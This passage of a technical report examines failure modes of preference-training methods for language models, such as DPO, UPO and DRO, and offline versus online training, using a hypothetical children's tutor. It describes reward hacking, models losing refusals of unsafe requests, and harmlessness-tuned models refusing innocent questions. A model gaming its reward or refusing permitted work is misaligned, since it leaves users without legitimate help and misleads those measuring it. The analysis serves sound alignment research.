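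The older 16-bit floating-point format overflows above 65,504, and a ratio that grows by a steady 1% per token passes that point after about 1,100 tokens. The ratio then becomes infinite. Multiplying infinity by zero gives NaN, and a single NaN in an update can spoil the whole network. Clipping the ratio after computing it doesn't always prevent this, because differentiating the clipped ratio can multiply a zero from the clip by an infinity from the exponential. Clipping the logarithm of the ratio before taking the exponential is safer.

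Badrinath and colleagues report occasional NaN losses and sudden explosions in their runs of A-LoL and offline PPO, often when safety had a larger weight than readability. A-LoL failed more often and needed some tuning of its clipping. They suspect that the sparse safety reward worsened the instability, though they did not test this. Their explanation is plausible because, if 5% of responses are unsafe, about one in five batches of 32 contains no unsafe responses, and the safety reward barely varies within those batches. Another batch may contain several large negative advantages.

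Badrinath and colleagues, who developed UPO, ran these tests of competing methods, and their results fit poorly with A-LoL's own. Baheti and colleagues, who developed A-LoL, found that it roughly matched DPO on LLaMA-7B, but in the UPO tests it cut the same model's judge score from 38.4 to 15.8. Baheti and colleagues trained only on preferred replies, whereas the UPO tests used both preferred and rejected replies and added a reward for preferred ones.

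### Weights that leave little data

Advantage-weighted likelihood contains no such ratio, but its exponential weights can let a few responses dominate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this. It equals the number of responses when all weights w are equal, and it is close to 1 when one response outweighs the rest. If the scaled advantage in the exponent is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective share of the data is

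(average of w)² / (average of w²) = e^(s²) / e^(2s²) = e^(−s²).

The effective share is 37% at s = 1 and 2% at s = 2. A batch of 32 is then equivalent to about 12 equally weighted responses at s = 1, while at s = 2 a single response often dominates the update. The formula also applies to importance ratios. For the 500-token answers above, where s ≈ 2.2, it gives an effective share of 0.7%.

Rewards with a limited range reduce the effective share less. In the tutor's file, with readability as the only reward and α = 2, the effective share is 50%. Increasing α further cannot push it below 30%, because 30% of the answers are plain and share the top score.

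The effective share depends mostly on whether the good responses or the bad ones are rare. With UPO's safety reward, if an unsafe response has 1/116 of a safe one's weight and 5% of responses are unsafe, the effective share is still 95%. If the designer instead rewards a quality that only 1% of responses have, and gives those responses 148 times the weight of the others, the effective share is 2.8%. Capping the weight at 20 raises it to 28% but weakens the reward. Standardising a reward for a rare quality makes the weights much more uneven. If one response in a thousand has the quality, its standardised score is about 32, and exponentiating that score with α/β = 1 gives a weight of about 50 trillion.

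### DRO's large gradients

DRO uses the logarithm of the ratio, so a 1% difference per token over 500 tokens, which multiplies the ratio by about 145, changes the bracketed term in its loss by only about 5β. That does not overflow, but it can outweigh a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

Badrinath and colleagues measured the norm (overall length) of DRO's gradient. The mean was 257 at β = 1 (written τ in their paper and in the original DRO paper), 131 at β = 0.5 and 21 at β = 0, where the penalty disappears. Most of the gradient at β = 1 therefore came from the penalty. They attribute this to the log-ratio, which starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and to the value network, which then grows with it. They also worry that larger models have larger gradients. This holds within each model family, but their LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had a mean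 norm of 268, compared with 899 for the Pythia model with 1.4 billion.

A large gradient norm is not in itself a sign of instability. UPO's norm peaked at about 20 and DRO's at about 100,000, but UPO's code divides its imitation loss by the length of the response, and KTO's slope and β shrink the rest. The optimiser in these runs, RMSprop, also divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a constant factor makes little difference. The trainer clipped gradients to a norm of 10, which would have shortened most of DRO's updates without changing their direction. The NaN losses in some DRO runs are stronger evidence of instability, although most runs performed reasonably. DRO's average judge score was 29.6, about the same as the starting model's.

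Richemond and colleagues, who developed DRO, describe it as stable. When they varied the learning rate of both networks from 0.00005 to 0.0005, the win rate against the starting model stayed between 78.4% and 78.9%, though it fell to 73.7% at 0.00001. The strength of the penalty mattered more, with win rates of 70.5% at β = 0.1, 78.9% at β = 1 and 76.6% at β = 5. Weakening the penalty to shrink the gradients may therefore reduce quality.

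The two accounts can both be right. Richemond and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1 and used models of at most 3 billion parameters. They saved a copy of the model every 2,000 steps and reported the best copy from each run, which would hide a run that went wrong late. The scaling may be important for auxiliary rewards because, at β = 1, the largest possible gap in a reward between 0 and 1 should change the odds of two answers by a factor of only 2.7. Noise in the log-ratio of a long answer can easily exceed this effect, which may be why DRO's results in the UPO tests hardly followed the weights on safety and readability.

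### A chosen response that loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so it can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The missing probability goes to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

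This could not happen if every answer had its own adjustable score, because raising A's score and lowering B's would always make A more likely. But in a language model the scores are linked. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and the score of each possible next token is the inner product of that hidden vector and the token's own vector.

Suppose the three answers to the sky question are single tokens with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (1, −1) and C = (−1, 2). For the label "A over B", DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction A − B = (0, 1). One unit of movement leaves A's score unchanged, lowers B's by 1 and raises C's by 2. The probabilities of A, B and C go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.24, 0.05, 0.71). With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the tutor gives C, the poor answer, most of the time. This happens because the first component, which A and B share,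 cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction happens to point towards C.

Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability shifted to variants such as a lower-case "yes". In a more practical experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a test set of such requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

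They attribute the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden representations. To score a pair, they sum the hidden vectors along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score marks a riskier pair. If the chosen sum is (3, 1), a rejected sum of (3, 0) gives a score of −1 and a rejected sum of (0, 3) gives −7. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an imitation term.

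The tutor's makers could easily create such pairs by simplifying the vocabulary of an explanation and labeling the simpler version as preferred, since the two texts would share most of their content. Pairs of whole answers that differ in approach as well as vocabulary should be safer.

### Smooth runs that end in rambling

In the UPO experiments, the clearest example of a smooth training run producing a bad model is the largest Pythia model trained with KTO, which rambled. DPO's median answer on that model was also more than five times as long as the chosen response, and A-LoL's was more than ten times. Badrinath and colleagues saw no explosion in the loss or gradients of the DPO and KTO runs. Both methods scored reasonably on LLaMA, so the problem probably comes from the combination of method and model. Likelihood displacement might contribute, because it can shift probability from the stored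 answers to text that keeps going, and an answer ends only when the model produces its stop token. Nobody has tested this link on these models.

An auxiliary reward on length, as in length-regularised DPO, targets rambling directly. A readability reward protects against it less, because a tutor can ramble in short words and sentences and still score well. A-LoL's LLaMA-7B model had a readability reward of 0.49, slightly above the starting model's 0.48, even though its judge score had fallen by more than half. A reward for detail would probably make the rambling worse.

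### Over-optimisation and two kinds of reward hacking

Rafailov and others reported in 2024 that DPO and similar methods over-optimise, much like reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its answers improve and then get worse, often before the end of the first pass through the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) offer a statistical explanation in *Sail into the Headwind*, tracing reward hacking to responses that appear in very few comparisons.

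In Type I reward hacking, a poor response looks good by luck. Suppose the tutor's file has 99 comparisons of A with B, in which A wins 72 times, and a single comparison of B with C. The adult picks C, which has a 27% chance of happening under the Bradley-Terry model. A and B each win some of their comparisons, so the gap between them settles at a finite value. No label favors B over C, so the loss keeps falling as C's lead over B grows without limit. Because of that one label, a model trained to completion with DPO gives C every time, and β only affects how long this takes.

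Type II reward hacking is the opposite case, in which a good response looks bad by chance. Suppose the dataset contains 99 comparisons of B with C, of which B wins 72, and one comparison of A with B, which A happens to lose. DPO then drives the probabilities of A, B and C to (0, 0.8, 0.2). The reference model gave A, the complete answer, half the time, so preference training has removed an ability the model already had.

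Rashidinejad and Tian prove that such accidents do not disappear as the dataset grows. In their Type I example, the best of three responses makes up more than half the data, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and DPO still loses more than 0.15 in expected reward with a probability of about 10% or more. This holds for any number of comparisons and any β. In their Type II example, the starting model is already the best possible one, and training lowers its expected reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. Staying close to the reference model therefore does not reliably prevent either error, because both can occur with only a small divergence.

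How much an auxiliary reward helps depends on where it enters the objective. The margin form cannot limit the effect of an unopposed label at any α. In gap regression, the preference part is a finite estimate. The readability part is exact even for a response that appears only once, so C's poor readability counts in full. But a learned auxiliary reward, such as a safety classifier, can be wrong about unusual text. With α/β = 5, an error of 0.5 in its score multiplies a response's odds by e^2.5, or about 12.

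### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Training can also fail smoothly on pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response. DPO gives such a pair less weight as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. For example, suppose β = 1 and the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is −3 under the reference model, and training has raised it to −1. The policy still favours the rejected response by a factor of e, but it has improved on the reference model by 2, so DPO gives the pair a weight of only σ(−2) ≈ 0.12.

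Pairs with a negative reference gap are common. They made up about 45% of UltraFeedback even when the reference was a Llama-3-8B model that had already gone through preference training. A better reference model therefore reduces the problem, but much of it remains.

Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) remedies this by replacing a negative reference gap with zero and leaving the rest of DPO unchanged. The pair above then has a weight of σ(1) = 0.73. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families. Relative gains can look large when scores are low, since a 41% gain on a 10% win rate adds only about four percentage points.

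HyPO also has a different optimum from DPO. In the running example the reference model favours A over B by 5 to 3, so HyPO treats the label "A over B" as DPO does but ignores the reference model for the label "B over A". With 73% of the labels for A, HyPO training stops at odds of 4.0 to 1, whereas the optimum of the penalised objective is 4.5 to 1. HyPO thus gives more weight to the labels and less to the reference model. That is reasonable if the reference model is weak, but DPO's fading weight is not a mistake under the penalised objective.

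An auxiliary reward inside the margin can make a pair's weight fade further or reverse the fading. Suppose the readability term changes the margin by 2 in the pair above. If the chosen response is the less readable one, the weight drops from 0.12 to σ(−4) = 0.02. If it is the more readable one, the weight rises to 0.50.

### Adding an imitation term

Adding an imitation term, −λ·log π_θ of the chosen response, to the loss directly counteracts displacement. In the example with the three vectors, λ of about 0.3 is enough to stop A's initial fall. The term also counters Type I reward hacking, because a policy that always answers C would have an infinite imitation loss on the 99 other chosen responses. With λ = 0.1 and β = 1, training on the file with the lucky win for C gives about (0.76, 0.17, 0.07), close to the correct optimum of (0.78, 0.17, 0.04). The term doesn't help with the file in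 which A lost its only comparison, because A is never a chosen response. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this in general for DPO with this term.

The weighted version of UPO also trains the model to imitate rejected responses. This keeps more of the probability on stored responses, which should reduce displacement, but it makes harmful ones more likely too unless the safety reward gives them a very small weight.

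Outside language, *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) made simulated robots safer by combining DPO with imitation of safe behaviour. The method cut safety violations by 60% to 92%, and removing the imitation term caused catastrophic drops in performance. However, the preference labels were unusually noisy. For each recorded action, the trainer generated a second one from the current policy and assumed it was worse if the recording was safe and better if the recording was unsafe. The paper reports that between 38% and 70% of these labels were false in the two tasks checked. Imitation is bound to matter more with such labels than with careful human ones.

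### Stronger penalties and cautious labels

χPO, a 2024 method by Huang and others, changes the penalty. It adds a χ² divergence, which is essentially the average of (z − 1)² under the reference model, where z is the ratio of policy to reference probability. The implicit reward then becomes β·(z + log z) instead of β·log z. Raising the implicit reward of a response by 3β takes a 20-fold increase in probability under DPO but only a 2.9-fold increase under χPO, so a badly overestimated response does less damage. The χ² divergence also has a direct link to the effective sample size, because the effective share under importance weights is 1/(1 + χ²). A policy with a small χ² divergence is one that the stored data can still describe.

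The guarantee for χPO assumes that the pairs come from the starting model. Rashidinejad and Tian show that it can fail for small β when the pairs come from elsewhere. Their method, POWER, replaces the KL penalty with a weighted form of entropy. In practice, this means dividing log-probabilities by length and adding an imitation term. POWER solves their Type I example but still fails on Type II.

For Type II they add labels that change during training. Each label starts at 1, meaning full confidence in the rater, and drifts towards the value at which the pair would stop moving the policy. If a pair's labels all agree, the policy's score gap for the pair, d, rises at a rate a·m·(l − σ(d)), while the current label, l, falls at a rate c·(l − σ(d)). Here m is the pair's share of the file, and the constants a and c set the two speeds. So d rises by a·m/c for every unit that l falls. With a/c =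 10 and a policy that starts undecided, a pair that makes up half the file ends at a predicted preference of 76%. A pair that makes up 1% ends at 51%, so the rare pair loses its influence before it can do much harm. In an ordinary file nearly every pair occurs once, so the method works only as far as the network treats similar pairs alike.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B with two preference datasets, of about 7,000 and about 61,000 pairs. Some runs started from a lightly trained base model and used existing responses. Others started from the instruction-tuned model and used responses it had written before training. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

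| Method | Small file, existing responses | Small file, own responses | Large file, existing responses | Large file, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| DPO with a fixed label error rate | 19.1 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 45.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
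| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Imitation helped DPO in only one of the four settings, so it seems more useful for preventing bad runs than for improving good ones. χPO did badly on existing responses but about as well as DPO on the model's own. Its guarantee would suggest this pattern, although the starting models also differed. Much of POWER's lead over DPO with existing responses may come from dividing by length. SimPO, an earlier method without a reference model, also divides by length and beats DPO in both of those settings. However, SimPO sharply reduced accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems in some runs, while POWER with changing labels maintained or improved it.

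The best evidence for discounting uncertain pairs is the difference of 2.0 to 3.6 points between the last two rows in every setting. A fixed error rate changed DPO's results by at most 1.5 points. These margins may not carry over to current models, because Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and is small by 2026 standards. A designer who adds readability to such a loss should discount the rater's label but not the readability score, because the readability formula is as accurate for rare pairs as for common ones.

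## What a fixed dataset cannot teach, compared with training on fresh samples

Even a stable run with accurate labels can learn directly only from the answers in its file. Coverage measures how well the file matches the policy that training should produce. If μ is the distribution that the stored responses came from, the coverage of a policy π is the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses, so lower is better. If the file contains answers in the same proportions as the reference model produces them, the optimal policy at α = 2 gives the plain answer B about twice as often as the file does (0.61 against 0.30), and its coverage is about 2. If B is missing from the file, the coverage is infinite.

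### An answer missing from the file

As the earlier comparison of offline losses showed, the tutor can't learn that B is readable from a file without B, except through what the network learns from other prompts. The same is true with preference pairs. If the file compares A only with C, R is zero for both, so α multiplies zero in every loss. The target odds of A over C are 18.5 to 1 whether α is 0, 2 or 100, and the loss doesn't constrain B.

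B's final probability then depends on how the network generalises. If each answer has its own adjustable score, DPO raises A's score by 1, lowers C's by 1, and leaves B at 17%. With the linked vectors from the previous section, A = (1, 0), B = (1, −1) and C = (−1, 2), the same training raises B to 48%. If B's vector is (−1, 1) instead, B falls to 11%. Readability does not affect any of these results.

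A fixed dataset often has no plain answer for a given prompt, even when the reference model generated the data. If each answer has a 30% chance of being plain, 49% of prompts with two stored answers would have no plain one, compared with only 6% of prompts with eight fresh samples.

An auxiliary reward makes the problem worse when it favours something rare in data collected for another purpose. If 1% of 10,000 stored answers are plain, the tutor has 100 examples to learn from, and a policy that answers plainly 60% of the time would give plain answers 60 times as often as they appear in the data. This was less of a problem for safety in the data of Badrinath and colleagues, because over 95% of responses were already safe.

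Fresh sampling is also limited, because it produces only answers that the policy sometimes writes. A run of 15,000 steps with 32 samples per step produces 480,000 answers. If the policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a billion attempts, the run has about a 0.05% chance of producing one. A few stored examples of that kind from a good teacher would help much more.

### Global and partial coverage

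Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need stronger coverage than on-policy reinforcement learning. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the reference model generated the stored responses, so μ = π_ref.

Global coverage means that one constant limits the ratio π/π_ref for every policy. In the running example the constant is 5, because a policy that always answers C does so five times as often as the reference model. Partial coverage limits the ratio only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference model. For a divergence of at most 0.1, the constant in the example is about 2.

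The two guarantees have the same form. The shortfall from the best penalised objective is at most proportional to

(coverage constant) · √ε,

where ε is the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the error is that of the implicit reward, and the constant is the global one. For on-policy training, it is the reward model's error, and the constant is the partial one for divergences up to 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest reward the model can output.

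The difference arises because DPO's loss is computed only on stored responses. Suppose the reference model gives only A and B, β is 1, and DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. Their probabilities then add up to e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and the other 10% goes to responses that the reference model never gives. This makes the KL divergence infinite, although the error barely changes the loss. On-policy training would sample some of those responses and penalise them.

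The separation is less sharp for real language models, which give every text some probability. The smallest probability among N responses is at most 1/N, so the global constant for 100-token texts is at least 10^470, which makes DPO's guarantee too weak to be useful in practice. But the on-policy guarantee can be weak too. With β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the permitted divergence is 2, which lets a policy raise a one-in-a-billion response to 11%. That is a ratio of about 10^8, compared with a global constant of 10^9 in this example. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow very large ratios, and they have to assume that the partial constant is reasonably small. The theorem shows one way offline training can fail, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap in practice.

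Song and colleagues show that DPO can raise the probability of the best response even when the dataset doesn't contain it, provided that rewards and policies depend linearly on known features and the data covers those features. Suppose the two features are completeness and plainness, and the dataset contains A (complete), B (plain) and C (neither), but not D, which is both. Relative to C, the total rewards at α = 2 are 2 for A, 3 for B and therefore 5 for D. If the reference model produces D 1% of the time, with that 1% taken from C, the optimal policy produces D 13% of the time. Without B in the dataset, plainness never varies, so no amount of training can determine its weight.

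### HyPO: stored labels and unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues' remedy is Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which is unrelated to the previous section's Hybrid-DPO, also called HyPO. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on stored pairs and samples new responses from the policy, which it uses only to estimate and penalise KL(π ‖ π_ref). The new responses need no labels or reward model.

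They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models, with three runs per setting. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while staying closer to the reference model. The main results do not include a DPO run with a larger β, which would also have reduced the divergence, so the benefit of the fresh samples themselves is uncertain. On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model.

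HyPO still performed worse than on-policy reinforcement learning. Badrinath and colleagues quote a 55.1% win rate for the on-policy method REBEL on nearly the same summarisation task with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which means HyPO closed about a third of the gap between DPO and REBEL. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one, but their theory doesn't cover this possibility.

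HyPO's fresh samples would be especially useful to the tutor's makers. They could score each sample with the readability formula and reward the plain ones, while still taking preferences from the stored labels.

### Comparisons that change only the age of the responses

Early comparisons in 2024 favoured fresh samples. Xu and others found that on-policy PPO outperformed DPO and, according to Song and colleagues, explained this by showing that DPO's loss permits undesirable policies that PPO rules out. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), by Tang and others at Google DeepMind, also found a clear advantage for on-policy methods, but reported that neither coverage nor data quality alone could convincingly explain it. Models trained offline were better than those trained on-policy at telling which of two responses was preferred, but worse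 at writing responses. The DPO loss is a classification loss, so this fits the earlier cases in which the loss fell while the model's answers got worse.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of fresh responses more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they replaced the model that generated the responses with the current policy. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the responses. In the online runs, they replaced it after every training step, and in the semi-online runs, they did so less often. They also ran GRPO, an on-policy method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

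For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. For general instructions, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and GPT-4o's judgments on two chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
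| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new writer every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only 24% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval. The chat result probably overstates how much worse offline training is in general. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes, so the offline run trained repeatedly on the same few responses while the online run got new ones each time. The gap was smaller in the mathematics runs, which drew on about 260,000 problems. A large offline dataset might therefore close part of the gap on chat.

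The comparison also supports the claim that coverage isn't the whole explanation. The starting model wrote the offline data, as the coverage theorem assumes, and offline DPO still did worse. Another likely cause is that the policy keeps training on stored pairs that correct mistakes it no longer makes. In the running example, when the reference model writes two different answers, 48% of the pairs compare A with B. After preference training, the poor answer C is rare, and that share rises to 77% in fresh pairs. Fresh data therefore puts more of the training on the choices that remain difficult.

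The responses don't have to be completely fresh. On mathematics, updating the model that generates them only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as online DPO. On chat, training was too unstable at the same interval, which would have covered about three passes through the prompts. Fresh responses also seem to reduce the loss of probability described in the previous section. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding an imitation term to online or semi-online DPO on mathematics, and they attribute this to the chosen responses not losing much probability.

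However, training on fresh samples can still worsen performance on a goal that the reward leaves out. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and math prompts, each with its own reward, raised accuracy to 57.3% and the AlpacaEval score to 65.6%. An on-policy tutor trained without a readability reward could drift towards difficult text, as an offline one does.

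### OffSeeker: research agents without online training

The strongest case for fixed data comes from research agents, for which fresh samples are particularly slow and expensive to collect because the agent searches the web and reads pages over many turns to answer a question. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained such an agent from Qwen3-8B without online reinforcement learning. They generated 66,000 difficult questions, had proprietary models research them, and trained the agent to imitate 33,000 good records of that research. The agent then attempted tasks several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

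The closest comparison is with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, which the OffSeeker team tested itself.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, imitation only | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
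| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, and their averages are almost equal. OffSeeker also scores close to some agents with around 30 billion parameters. It is slightly above WebSailor-32B on BrowseComp-ZH (26.6 against 25.5) and slightly below it on GAIA (51.5 against 53.2).

These comparisons mix differences in data with differences in training, so they don't show that online training adds nothing. DPO improved OffSeeker by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online reinforcement learning improved WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, by 6.7 to 15.8 points over its imitation-trained version on four benchmarks, but it changed three scores for DeepDive-9B by only −0.6 to +3.0 points. OffSeeker gained most of its ability by imitating records that other models had produced. A fixed dataset can therefore contain better behaviour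 than the policy could find by sampling from itself.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues put the cost of search calls at zero for OffSeeker's training and at over $2,918 for WebExplorer's and $4,300 for DeepDive's. This overstates the saving, because the zero leaves out the searches needed to create OffSeeker's data. In their own trial of online training, 50 steps cost about $350. Each step used 128 questions with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 51,000 attempts. OffSeeker's imitation records and DPO pairs required at least 54,000 attempts, not counting those that the filters removed. At the same cost per attempt, its data would have cost at least $370.

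The saving comes from reusing the data. The team trained models of three sizes and tuned their settings without repeating the web searches for the imitation data, and other researchers can now do the same. Processor time may cost more than the searches, though. The trial took 20 to 30 minutes per step on 64 processors, or at least 1,070 processor-hours in total, which would exceed the search fees at any price above 33 cents per processor-hour.

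### Whether UPO was right to leave out on-policy baselines

Badrinath and colleagues tested UPO only against offline methods because generating fresh samples takes so much compute. With LLaMA-13B or a larger model, they needed between 40 minutes and 2.5 hours to generate 512 answers on eight A100 GPUs. Even at the faster rate, a batch of 32 takes 2.5 minutes, so generating the batches for 15,000 steps would take 26 days.

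That speed is far below what the hardware allows. LLaMA-13B occupies about 26 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and an A100 reads 1.5 to 2 TB from memory per second. Generating one token for every response in a batch requires reading the whole model once, which takes about 15 milliseconds. If each of the eight GPUs handles four responses of 300 tokens, the batch takes about 5 seconds. Long prompts and inefficient software add time, but even at 20 seconds per batch, generation would take three and a half days instead of 26.

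Badrinath and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per example for the training itself, or one day for the same 480,000 examples. On-policy training would then take about two to five times as long as offline training. This is much closer to the factor of three that they use for REBEL than to the factor of about 27 implied by their 26-day estimate. Actual runs also suggest that on-policy training needs less compute than they estimated. The on-policy runs in the MODPO experiments took at most 34 GPU hours per model, compared with about 5,000 for the estimate, though those runs were probably much smaller.

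These are calculations, and a measurement with current text-generation software on UPO's long prompts would be better. But efficient software should cut the 26 days to less than a week on the same processors, and the H200s that Lanchantin and colleagues used read memory two to three times faster. Computing time is no longer a good reason to omit an on-policy baseline, at least for one or two of the five models.

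They also argue that the extra computation would be better spent on a larger model. On the summary task, REBEL had a win rate of 55.1% with 1.4 billion parameters, while DPO had 68.4% with 6.9 billion and took roughly the same computation to train. The comparison is useful for someone with a fixed training budget and a free choice of model. It doesn't isolate the effect of offline training, because the larger model was probably better before training with either method. The larger model also needs about five times the computation per answer, so a tutor with many users would soon cost more overall. A designer who already uses the largest model they can afford doesn't have this option.

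The tutor's makers could add a round of new answers to the old file, a middle course between training on the file alone and generating answers at every step. At 5 to 20 seconds per batch, a 13-billion-parameter model would take between one and four hours to write two new answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The makers would score readability with the formula and estimate the preference part with a reward model, with the usual risk of over-optimisation. People could also label some of the new pairs. Bose and colleagues claim to prove that combining stored preferences with new labels takes fewer samples than using either alone. If the model hardly ever writes plainly, though, the makers should first buy a few hundred plain explanations written by teachers, because more samples from that model would contain very few.

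## Measuring a model trained on several objectives

Whether the tutor's makers train on stored answers or fresh ones, they still have to find out if the readability reward helped. A higher score after training may be due to the reward, but also to errors in the scorer, a judge's bias towards long answers, a weak baseline or luck. Badrinath and colleagues' UPO experiments are a good case to work through because the researchers compared nine training methods on five models and published enough detail for others to check the arithmetic.

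### Training and testing with the same scorer

Badrinath and colleagues deliberately used the same public toxicity classifier to compute UPO's safety reward and to measure its safety results. They wanted to know whether training raises the reward it is given, and they argue that a different scorer might give results that conflict with those of the one used in training. Their choice suits that question, because a method that can't raise its own training reward on new prompts isn't worth testing further. But the tutor's makers want to know whether children will see fewer harmful answers, and for them a conflict between two scorers' results is useful information.

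Suppose 10% of the tutor's answers to risky questions are harmful: 6% are rude, and 4% politely give dangerous advice. A classifier that reacts to offensive language detects only the rude ones. If training reduces rude answers to 1% and doesn't change the rate of dangerous advice, measured harm falls by 83%, but actual harm falls by 50%.

One of the paper's examples falls outside the categories that UPO's classifier covers. Asked how to take heroin, the KTO model describes several ways and mentions finding a dealer, while the UPO model warns that the drug is dangerous and illegal. UPO's answer is clearly safer, but the classifier would probably rate both as harmless because the KTO answer contains no offensive language. UPO's benefit may therefore extend beyond what the classifier detects, though a handful of examples can't show how often.

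The results also depend on how a violation is defined. In the main results, an answer violates a category if its estimated probability of offence is more than 0.001 above that of the chosen response in the data. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.001, an answer at 0.003 counts as much as one at 0.9. Badrinath and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.1, which is closer to a difference a reader would notice. With that threshold, on LLaMA-7B and the 20% most unsafe prompts, UPO had 57% fewer toxicity violations than offline PPO trained on preferences alone, and 64% fewer than DPO. This is better evidence than the main results, although neither baseline had a safety reward.

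Scoring a model's answers with a held-out scorer, meaning one that played no part in training, is an easy next step. Lee and colleagues rescored the answers each method had already produced, using other reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to hit target values of particular scorers, fell far behind.

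The second scoring also exposed a fault in a training reward. On the Helpful and Harmless dataset, models told to prioritise harmlessness had begun to refuse innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer rewarded these refusals, so testing with it alone would have counted them as progress, but the held-out scorer penalised them.

A held-out scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the scorer used in training. UPO's reading level is already a consensus of several readability formulas, so another formula would be a weak check. A tutor could satisfy them all with short, choppy sentences that explain nothing. A better check would be to have children read some of the answers and test their comprehension. This is expensive, but about a hundred answers would be enough to reveal a large failure.

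To measure safety, the makers could give human raters a random sample of answers and, separately, the answers on which two scorers disagree most. The random sample gives an estimate of how often the tutor's answers are unsafe. The disagreements help show which scorer is wrong and why, but they can't give an estimate of that rate because they weren't chosen at random.

### One judge, several qualities

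UPO's judge score combines several qualities into one choice, so you can't tell from a higher score which of them improved. GPT-4 Turbo saw two answers and had to pick the one that was safer and more helpful without being needlessly long or complex.

Safety can explain only part of UPO's 12-point lead over KTO. If 5% of KTO's answers were unsafe, a slightly higher rate than in the training data, and UPO turned all those losses into wins, the judge score would rise by at most five points. The rest must come from helpfulness, brevity or simplicity.

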